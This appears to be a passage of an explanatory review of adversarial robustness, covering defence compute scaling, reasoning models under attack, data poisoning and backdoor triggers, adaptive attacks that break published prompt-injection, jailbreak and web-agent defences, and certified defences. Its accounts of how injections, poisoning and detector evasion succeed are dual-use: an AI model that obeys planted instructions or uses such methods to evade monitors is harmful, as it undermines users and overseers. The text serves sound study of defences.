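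Canale measured how much computing adversarial training took to bring GCG's success rate down to 10%. The rate had to remain at or below that level at the next test, and accuracy on ordinary examples had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. On the spam task, the required computing grew as

(number of parameters)^0.60

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much defence computing. Pretraining a Pythia model ten times as large takes ten times as much computing, so defence becomes a smaller share of the total. That share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, although the absolute amount rose more than thirtyfold.

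| Task | Exponent | Defence computing for a model ten times as large (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 4.0 times (2.6 to 6.0) |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 2.2 times (1.4 to 3.5) |
| Password | 0.40 | 2.5 times (1.7 to 3.5) |
| Word length | 0.49 | 3.1 times (1.5 to 6.0) |

The main weakness is that the training procedure changed with model size. To spend similar amounts of compute on each model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest classifiers 60 rounds and the largest only five, and they strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small ones. Canale notes that this probably made small models seem to need more compute to defend, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a procedure, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, so the compute needed for defense could fall as models grow or rise almost in proportion to their size.

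The estimate also holds the attack fixed at 128 rounds of GCG, so it doesn't measure how well a large classifier would withstand an attacker who responds by searching longer. It depends on the training method too. When the classifiers were trained on random tokens instead, no classifier of any size reached the 10% target against GCG, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. Canale presents robustness in these classifiers as a stand-in for one kind of safety problem and makes no claim about current leading models.

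### Scoring models that do not become safer with size

Some text models give a score instead of a category. A search engine may use a reranker, which scores passages by relevance to a query. Chatbot developers use reward models, which score possible answers so that the chatbot can learn to give better ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) counts an attack on these models as successful if it makes a bad text outscore a good one, or if an irrelevant sentence raises a text's score.

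One study compared three reward models from the same series, with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The developers had trained all three on 26 million pairs of better and worse answers, apparently without adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. Attacks that inserted an irrelevant sentence succeeded more often as the models got larger. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results show that a larger model can be easier to attack than a smaller one from the same series.

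Tamber and colleagues also tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. Before adversarial training, inserting an irrelevant sentence raised a reranker's score for a relevant passage in 21.1% of cases. Training against gradient-guided token swaps left this rate almost unchanged, at 21.8%. Training on inserted sentences cut it to 0.2%, but token swaps still succeeded in every case. Combining four training methods reduced the rate for inserted sentences to 0.3% and increased the average number of steps in a token-swap attack from 62 to 151. Token swaps still succeeded 94.5% of the time when the attacker could take up to 512 steps and test 256 candidates at each.

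The same kind of training can look far more effective when the attacker has a much smaller search budget, as Tamber and colleagues showed for a retriever, a model that finds passages in a large collection. In such cases, the number of steps an attack takes is more informative than its success rate, because it shows how much harder the attacker has to work.

### Computing power spent on the answer

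Developers can also use more computation each time a model responds, by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes attacks less successful. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from their employer, OpenAI, and did no adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

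Many of the tests used arithmetic and other mathematical problems. The prompt told the model to ignore the text between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the space with examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a second language model proposed an attack, was shown how the target had responded and tried again, up to 25 times.

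When the attacker's effort was fixed, the attack's success rate in many of these tests approached zero as the model used more computing to answer. The rate sometimes rose at first, because o1-mini sometimes failed to follow the attacker's pattern at all when it used very little computing.

The researchers also planted hostile instructions in web pages that the model read to answer a question. More reasoning brought the attack success rate to zero in most settings. This experiment is closer to the contract example, where a supplier might use prompt injection to influence a model's report. But the attacker in the experiment only added instructions to output a particular word and left the rest of the page intact. A supplier controls the whole contract, so it can also make the renewal clause hard to understand.

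Extra reasoning helped much less when the rule was unclear. In one test, the attacker sought information that could aid misuse and could phrase the request freely. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how much computing the model used. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because removing any sign of bad intent could make a forbidden request acceptable under the model's policy. In a separate trial, human attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest computing level and 22.6 at the highest.

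If the company is asking whether a contract renews automatically, more reasoning could help a model, because that question often has a definite answer. Deciding whether a summary gives the renewal clause enough prominence is a matter of judgement, and the model would need clearer instructions before extra computing could help.

An attacker can also try to shorten the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this and made o1-mini easier to mislead, but o1-preview was much more resistant. The company could send contracts with unusually short reasoning to a lawyer. An attack with full access to the model's parameters remained quite effective at the highest computing levels tested if the attacker could optimise enough of the input.

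Two later papers limit how far these results apply. One of them, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), found that smaller, openly available reasoning models can also benefit from more inference-time computing, but that more computing consistently makes a model less robust if the attacker can see its intermediate steps. One likely reason is that a longer chain of reasoning has more places where harmful or confidential material can appear. This matters little if a supplier only wants the wrong verdict, but a great deal if the model's notes contain the company's negotiating position and the supplier can read them.

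*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and that model size doesn't explain the pattern. The paper hypothesizes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If so, even light training on attacked examples should increase the benefit of each additional unit of computing. A company would then do better to combine adversarial training with longer reasoning than to replace adversarial training with it.

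### Data that the attacker supplies

More data can also give attackers more opportunities if they write some of it. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training set to make the trained model misbehave. A common aim is to create a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a particular phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a larger training set did not weaken the effect of poisoned documents. They pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the required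 number stays constant, the required share shrinks as the data set grows. For example, 250 documents are 0.025% of a million but 0.00025% of a hundred million.

That study mainly concerns the pretraining of language models, and making a model produce gibberish after a trigger is a simpler goal than making a classifier misjudge a renewal clause. But a company that builds its classifier on a pretrained language model, as Howe and colleagues did, may inherit a backdoor from text that someone else collected. The experiments don't show whether such a backdoor would survive the company's own training or affect the new task. The suppliers who wrote the company's contracts could also poison them. Souly and colleagues found a similar dependence on the number of poisoned examples when they trained existing models further on a smaller data set.

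Labels give the company some protection if a lawyer reads every training contract and labels it correctly. A supplier can then choose the words but not the label, which makes it harder to train the classifier to treat a certain phrase as a sign of "no renewal clause". The supplier could still put the phrase in many contracts that have no renewal clause, and later add it to one that does. Self-training weakens the protection because the classifier's own predictions become the labels for contracts that no lawyer has read. In litigation, the people who label the training documents may have an interest in the result.

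It is unclear whether larger models resist poisoning better. Canale's review of earlier work lists a study of models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters in which the larger ones were more susceptible. In his own pilot experiment, he planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and then tried to remove it with further training. When the training examples included the trigger phrase, 128 to 256 of them were enough to remove the backdoor. When they didn't, it survived in four of the five models. A company that suspects a supplier of poisoning its data usually couldn't include the trigger phrase, because only the supplier would know it.

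## Tests of published defences by adaptive attackers

To check whether a defence that has stopped known attacks is as robust as reported, researchers keep its published threat model and attack it again with full knowledge of how it works. They choose defences with strong published results and compare the robust accuracy they measure with the published figure. Both figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, so if the second is lower, the first test was too weak.

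Four studies have tested whole groups of published defences against adaptive attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three conferences. Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve language-model defences.

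| Study | Defences attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors of attacked images | All 10 failed |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 defences, mostly for images | 6 failed fully and 1 partly; 2 held |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences, nearly all with an adaptive test by their developers | All 13 fell below their published figures |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 defences for language models | All 12 failed, most of them with attack success above 90% |

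Only two of these 44 defences kept their published accuracy, and both were forms of adversarial training. The samples were not random, but the researchers don't seem to have picked easy targets. Athalye and colleagues took every defence at the conference that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but had no mathematical proof. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that covered many different ideas and reported on all of them.

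Nicholas Carlini co-authored all four studies, so they measure what a few very skilled attackers can do. That would matter a great deal if the attacks had failed, but a successful attack is easier to check because anyone can run the altered input through the classifier. Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues attacked agreed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth didn't reply.

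### Detectors that learned the wrong difference

A detector of attacked images can work only if they differ from ordinary images in some way that the attacker can't remove. Carlini and Wagner found that, in the detectors they examined, the differences came from the particular attacks the developers had used. One detector for handwritten digits looked for unusual activity in statistical components that contribute little to ordinary digits. Those components corresponded to the pixels around the edge of the image, which are almost always blank in that data set but which common attacks happened to change. An attacker who leaves the edge pixels alone removes this difference, and attacked photographs from CIFAR-10 didn't show it at all.

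Another detector, which read the inner layers of the network, caught 99% of simple attacks. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of stronger attacks by someone unaware of the detector, and it wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. The detector gave no protection once the attacker knew about it and searched for images that would fool both it and the classifier. The average alteration had to be 34% larger, but it was still too small to see.

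The most resistant of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Their first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the attacked images. After working out why the search was doing badly, they gave it a better objective and succeeded 98% of the time. The first attack alone would have led them to greatly overestimate the detector's robustness. They still call it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, because the alterations to photographs had to be about five times larger, though they remained imperceptible.

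Keeping a defence's details secret didn't help much either. An attacker who knew one detector's design but not its parameters trained his own copy on separate data, and 98% of the images he prepared against the copy also fooled the original.

### Hidden gradients

The usual white-box search follows the gradient, so it fails if the gradient is useless. Suppose the loss rises like a staircase as an image changes. Each step is flat, so the search finds a slope of zero and has no direction to follow, even though the loss still rises from step to step and the images that fool the classifier still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on it, though some of the developers had not intended this.

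One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones, so the input changed in steps rather than smoothly. Another resized each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient at one size was a poor guide to the gradient at the next. PixelDefend tried to clean the image through a long series of computations, over which a gradient can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large. Athalye and colleagues got around all three defences by estimating the overall trend in the classifier's output instead of relying on the local gradient.

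The table gives robust accuracy when the attacker may change each number in the image by up to about 8 brightness levels. The last row comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who attacked a network with a component designed to destroy the gradient.

| Defence | Published test | Later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
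| Random resizing | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Gradient-destroying component with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |

The developers of random resizing considered an attack that covered more of the possible sizes but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Of the seven attacks, only the one on Defense-GAN, which swaps an image of a digit for a similar one from an image generator, fell short of full success. Defense-GAN still classified 55% of attacked digits correctly, although Athalye and colleagues argue that this was due to flaws in how the swap works in practice, not to the principle behind it.

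Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust, since adversarial training alone scored 47% on photographs under the same limit. If the defence also hides the gradient from the inner search for attacks during training, the search finds only weak attacks, and the network trains only on those.

The published results for thermometer encoding already showed that the white-box attack used to test it was too weak. Attacks built on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can use any attack that a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

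### Developers who attacked their own defences

These failures led researchers to test new defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defence came with such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. All thirteen defences in their sample still failed. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence instead of working out how to beat their own.

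One typical detector adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores shift too much. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks tend to produce images that the classifier either gets wrong with unusual confidence or places just across the decision boundary, and the detector had learned to recognise both. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores resembled those of ordinary images in confidence and in stability under noise. The detector caught none of them but still rejected some unaltered images.

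Another defence, a set of adversarially trained detectors, was only partly broken. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done everything right and expected it to hold. The only flaw they found was in the developers' own attack, which used part of its permitted alteration on detectors it did not need to fool. Correcting this reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in the other, at a false positive rate of 5%. Doubling the length of the search and restarting it ten times reduced accuracy by only one more point, so these figures may be close to the defence's true robustness. Even 37% was less than adversarial training achieves by itself.

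Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences with existing techniques, but no single attack would have worked against every one. They conclude that a person has to design the attack for each defence. A company buying a filter therefore can't rely on a standard test suite to show whether it will withstand adaptive attackers.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues found that by 2025 most researchers who defend language models still tested against fixed collections of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it. The study's own attacks used feedback from the target to search for a text that worked. In the version used most, a second language model wrote a hostile text, received the target's response, and tried again, up to 800 times.

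Eight of the twelve defences guarded against prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out office tasks while reading messages and files that may contain planted instructions. The table shows results for seven of them, each added to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
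| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching only change the prompt. The first marks which text to trust, and the second repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks on such defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive ones at least 95%. Spotlighting is only partly responsible for the 1%, because it was tested on a model already trained against prompt injection, where static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time with no added defence. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely reduced the success of even static attacks. A third defence of this family, a prompt optimised by its developers against known requests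 for harmful content, failed 98% of the time.

Defences that trained the model on examples of attacks did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, the best documented of the three, compared with a published rate of 2%. Attacks on the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, succeeded every time.

The next four defences in the table are detectors. Three let through at least 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of harmless mail.

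MELON relies on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. It runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions, since the instructions for them must then have come from the document. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3, the attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time when he didn't know about the check and 95% when he did. Data Sentinel, the other defence of this kind, tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading a suspect text. The attacker evaded this test and made the target model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with more than 80% accuracy.

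The results also depended on the model. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, static attacks never succeeded, with or without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates, but they didn't test this.

The search was also less effective than human attackers. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had tried, it succeeded in 69%, while the participants in a prize competition together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them took part and the search was run once. The best single participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

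Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack could not work against these defences in most of the chosen tasks. Such defences suit only some jobs. A contract classifier, for example, can't use one because its verdict has to depend on what the supplier wrote.

### Fixed lists and moving targets

A classifier trained on part of a fixed list of attacks can catch all the rest and still miss a new one. Suppose the company collects fifty contracts with disguised renewal clauses, trains a classifier on forty, and finds that it catches the other ten. If most of the fifty hid the clause in a footnote, the classifier may have learned to flag footnotes. The next supplier will look for a disguise that passes rather than pick one at random from the fifty, and he is most likely to find it among kinds the list doesn't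 include. A longer list helps against the disguises on it and others that share their surface features.

Adversarial training generates attacks against the latest version of the network throughout training, rather than using a fixed list. The two defences that survived in 2018 give a rough idea of how much this matters. One was standard adversarial training. The other added attacked images computed against an earlier network to the training set and, to save computation, used only weak, one-step attacks on the new network. With changes of up to about 4 brightness levels, Athalye and colleagues put the second method's accuracy at about 16%, compared with over 70% for the first. The second method counts as a survivor only because its developers had tested it properly and claimed no higher accuracy.

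Adversarial training offers little protection if it uses a weak attack to find its training examples, as happened with the thermometer encoding network. Tramèr and colleagues found the same with ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. The accuracy under attack of its adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, although the same network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

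Even a strong search for attacks covers only the kinds of alteration it is set up to try. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, text classifiers that had learned to resist adversarial tokens at the end of a message were still vulnerable to tokens at the start. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this failure to generalise among the main drawbacks of adversarial training, along with lower ordinary accuracy and poor scaling to large models. Poor scaling may be less of a problem for text classifiers, because Canale's estimates for them showed the resources needed for defence growing more slowly than model size.

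### Two tests from 2026

Later work applied the same kind of test to models that operate a web browser for a user. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built 360 web pages with deceptive pop-ups. An attack counted as successful only if the model went on to do something harmful, such as typing a password into the attacker's page, before any alarm was raised. The attacker knew how the defence worked but could not access its parameters, and could revise each page in up to ten rounds of feedback. On average, attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time across ten defence set-ups for models that see only the screen, and 91.99% of the time across eleven for models that also read the page's code.

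Adaptation does not fully explain those figures. The pop-ups looked like routine notices, and the harmful address appeared only in the page's code. A defence that inspects screenshots therefore lacked evidence it needed, however well its developers had trained it.

The other test concerns detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked four detectors that monitor a model's internal activity. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, they report that detection fell to nearly zero, with each detector set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. Judging by their figures, one of the four caught about 4% of the adaptive attacks on the older open model Llama 2, so it was no more likely to flag an attack than a harmless prompt.

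The same paper proposes a new detector, which tracks how a prompt's internal representation moves from layer to layer, and reports that it still catches 85% of adaptive attacks on another small model. This result may hold up, but so far the evidence is an adaptive test by the detector's own developers, and nearly all of the thirteen defences from 2020 had also been tested this way by their developers.

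### What the attacker has to spend

A successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but it doesn't show how much effort the attack took or how often anyone would attempt it. The researchers who run these tests mostly leave effort out on purpose. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if nobody could carry out that much computation. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day.

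A company with a few hundred suppliers might still be happy with a filter that each supplier would need a day on a cluster to beat. In the 2025 study, however, most attacks used much less than the allowed budget. Against the four detectors on Gemini, the median successful search took 21 to 46 queries, depending on the detector, though the attacker could see the detector's confidence score after each query.

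Even 46 queries are too many for a supplier who sends three contracts a year, but he could practise on his own copy of the detector unless it is Model Armor, the only proprietary one of the four.

Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. They report, for example, that PIGuard stopped every static attack on Gemini, but that the model completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it.

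## Certified defences

An attack may fail only because it is too weak, as the tests of published defences showed. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no alteration within a stated set changes the classifier's answer on a given input. It therefore also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and has a certificate for. *LiST* (2026) points out that it is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit. If a classifier has 50% certified accuracy and 70% accuracy under the best attack, its true robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%.

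A certificate proves that the answer for one input is stable, not that it is correct. Suppose the company certifies its answer on a contract against changes to any five words. The supplier may already have altered that contract. If he changed five words or fewer, the original would have got the same answer, so he gained nothing. If he changed more than five, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the original would have got the same answer.

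### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used certificate for large networks comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The method can use any classifier as its base classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the base classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. If the base classifier is wrong on only a few copies, the result does not change.

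The proof is simplest with two categories. Suppose the base classifier gives the right answer on a share p of the noisy copies, and an attacker then moves the image by a distance r. The new noisy copies form a cloud of the same shape around a different centre, and the two clouds overlap. The attacker does best if the base classifier's errors are where the new cloud is densest compared with the old one. Cohen and colleagues show that in this worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates right answers from wrong ones. The share of right answers after the move is therefore at least

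Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The right answer keeps its majority while this share is above one half, which is true for every r smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by a distance of 1, the right answer still gets at least 63% of the vote. With more than two categories, the radius also depends on the runner-up's share.

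The radius is a Euclidean distance, with each number in the image scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 numbers in a standard ImageNet photograph, each can change by less than one level.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can be of any size or design. R is also the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p alone, because some base classifier with that p fails just beyond R.

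Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample. If 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least about 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the lower bound on p stays slightly below 1, and the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying larger changes takes more noise, which makes the image harder to classify.

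Cohen and colleagues needed 100,000 copies and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. An answer without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the program then abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close to call. An attacker can force more abstentions by moving an image almost as far as the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. A spammer could use this to overload a filter. It doesn't help a supplier if the company sends every abstention to a lawyer, who then reads the clause.

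### What the certificates cost in accuracy and computing

Smoothing works only if the base classifier can recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead removed the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. Both models were already public and needed no further training.

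*DensePure* (2022) runs the denoiser several times on each noisy copy and takes a vote on the results. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser misjudges some of the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier trained on. They searched for the noise that misled the classifier most and trained the classifier on it, which is adversarial training applied to the noise. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

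| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| *DensePure* | 77.8% (84.0%) | 67.0% (80.2%) | 25.8% (67.8%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) |

Without smoothing, Carlini and colleagues' classifier labels 88.6% of ordinary images correctly. Smoothing lowers that accuracy by about 6 points at the noise level that works best for radius 0.5, and by almost 29 points at the level that works best for radius 3.

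Small differences in the table mean little. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so chance could move their 74% by 8 or 9 points. Results also vary between laboratories. At radius 1, the method of Carlini and colleagues scores 54.3% in their own paper and 59.8% in *DensePure*. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports only 41.4% for the same method with another classifier.

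Lei and colleagues also timed the methods on one graphics processor, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. *DensePure* with five votes per copy took 52 minutes per image, and the method of Carlini and colleagues took almost four minutes. Lei and colleagues' own method, a single network trained to handle noisy images directly, took six seconds and certified 62.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 45.2% at radius 1. If contracts took as long as photographs, a company with 3,000 contracts a year would need one processor for 109 days with *DensePure* and for five hours with the single network.

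Choosing a noise level is a compromise, because low noise can't certify large changes and high noise reduces accuracy on small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose the level for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the noise level and for the classification. On ImageNet, this method certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. In the same study, a single noise level of 0.5 certified slightly more images at the two smaller radii but none at radius 2.

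All these figures are far below the best results under attack. In the usual CIFAR-10 threat model, the attacker can change each number in the image by up to 8 levels, which allows a total distance of about 1.74. A certificate with radius 1.75 covers all such changes, but Sun and colleagues could give one for only 8.8% of test images. The best adversarially trained network classifies about 75% correctly under attack. The gap is partly because the certificate must also cover many changes that the threat model forbids, such as large changes to a few pixels. Certificates designed for small changes to every pixel do better. One in Tramèr's comparison covered changes of up to 4 levels on 39% of images. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from weak proofs and how much from attacks that nobody has found.

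### Lipschitz limits and bound propagation

A Lipschitz certificate relies on a limit on how fast the classifier's score can change, called the Lipschitz constant, and needs no random votes. The certified radius is the score's distance from the decision threshold divided by this constant. Finding the exact constant for a network is computationally hard, so developers multiply the limits of the individual layers, which often gives a value that is far too high. For example, if each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024, and a score 0.8 from the threshold certifies a radius of less than 0.001.

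Designers can build a network from layers that never stretch distances, which gives the whole network a Lipschitz limit of 1. The main tool is the orthogonal matrix, which rotates its input without changing its length. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to keep matrices orthogonal during training with less computation, and built networks with up to 2 billion parameters. The largest certified 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. The larger network's ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, about half that of the best smoothed classifiers. But a single run gives both the answer and a certificate with no chance of sampling error.

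Bound propagation calculates limits on a network's output scores across all allowed perturbations. It starts with the range each input number can take, works out the range each unit in the next layer can reach, and continues to the output. If the right category's lowest possible score is above every other category's highest, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. The ranges usually grow too wide because they don't capture how units depend on one another. For example, two identical units always have the same value, but if each can range from 0.8 to 1.2, their separate ranges allow a difference of up to 0.4.

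In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that no certified defence without random sampling had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Exact methods, which determine whether a harmful alteration exists, had scaled only to networks with about 100,000 units. Sun and colleagues still describe methods without random sampling as scaling poorly to large models, though Hu and colleagues' networks are unusually large for such methods.

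### Whether size and data improve certificates

With smoothing, larger models and more data can improve robustness without adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger classifiers classify damaged images more accurately, and under smoothing, accuracy on randomly damaged images determines the certified radius. Carlini and colleagues could therefore raise certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57% for the best earlier methods to 71.1% just by combining two strong public models. Their approach helped much less with heavy noise, and at radius 3 it did worse than several older methods.

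Lei and colleagues report that certified accuracy rose with model size and the number of images per training step, and had not levelled off. A deeper version of their network raised certified accuracy from 45.6% to 51.2% at radius 1, but only from 63.0% to 64.0% at radius 0.5.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of size more systematically, on 400 ImageNet categories at radius 1. Making the network four times as wide, with about sixteen times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The second doubling of width helped slightly more than the first. Adding layers stopped helping sooner, and certified accuracy was 26.9% at 64 layers and 26.8% at 128.

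On CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset, making the network larger could alone do harm. The table shows results for networks of the same depth, with and without computer-generated training images.

| Parameters | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
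| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

At radius 0.42, generated images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy by 11.6 points, and doubling the network's size then added less than one point. Hu and colleagues attribute the earlier loss to overfitting on a small data set. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly concluded that in adversarial training, a network too large for its data wastes computing power. The certified results are more secure in one respect, because no stronger attack can later reduce them.

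### Certificates for text

Gaussian noise can't meaningfully be added to words, but a program can delete words at random instead. *RS-Del* (2023) developed this method for sequences in general and tested it on malware detection, and *CERT-ED* (2024) adapted it to text classification with any number of categories. Each sample keeps a random selection of a document's words in their original order. The base classifier classifies each sample, and the defence returns the most common answer.

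Suppose that each sample keeps a word with probability 5%, and that a supplier replaces five words of a contract. Imagine deleting the same positions from the original and the altered version. A sample misses all five replaced words with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The two shortened texts are then identical, so the base classifier must classify them the same way. The replacement can therefore change at most 23% of the votes. If the classifier flags more than 73% of samples of the original as containing a renewal clause, it will also flag at least half of the altered samples. For m replaced words, the required share of votes is 1.5 − 0.95^m.

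| Words replaced | Chance that a sample misses them all | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 55% |
| 5 | 77% | 73% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 13 | 51% | 99% |
| 14 | 49% | impossible |
| 200 | 0.004% | impossible |

Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 13 replaced words. The same calculation covers inserted words, because a sample with all of them deleted is a sample of the original text. An added 100-word paragraph is far beyond the limit. To tolerate 200 changed words, the program would have to keep less than 0.35% of the words, or about 17 in a 5,000-word contract.

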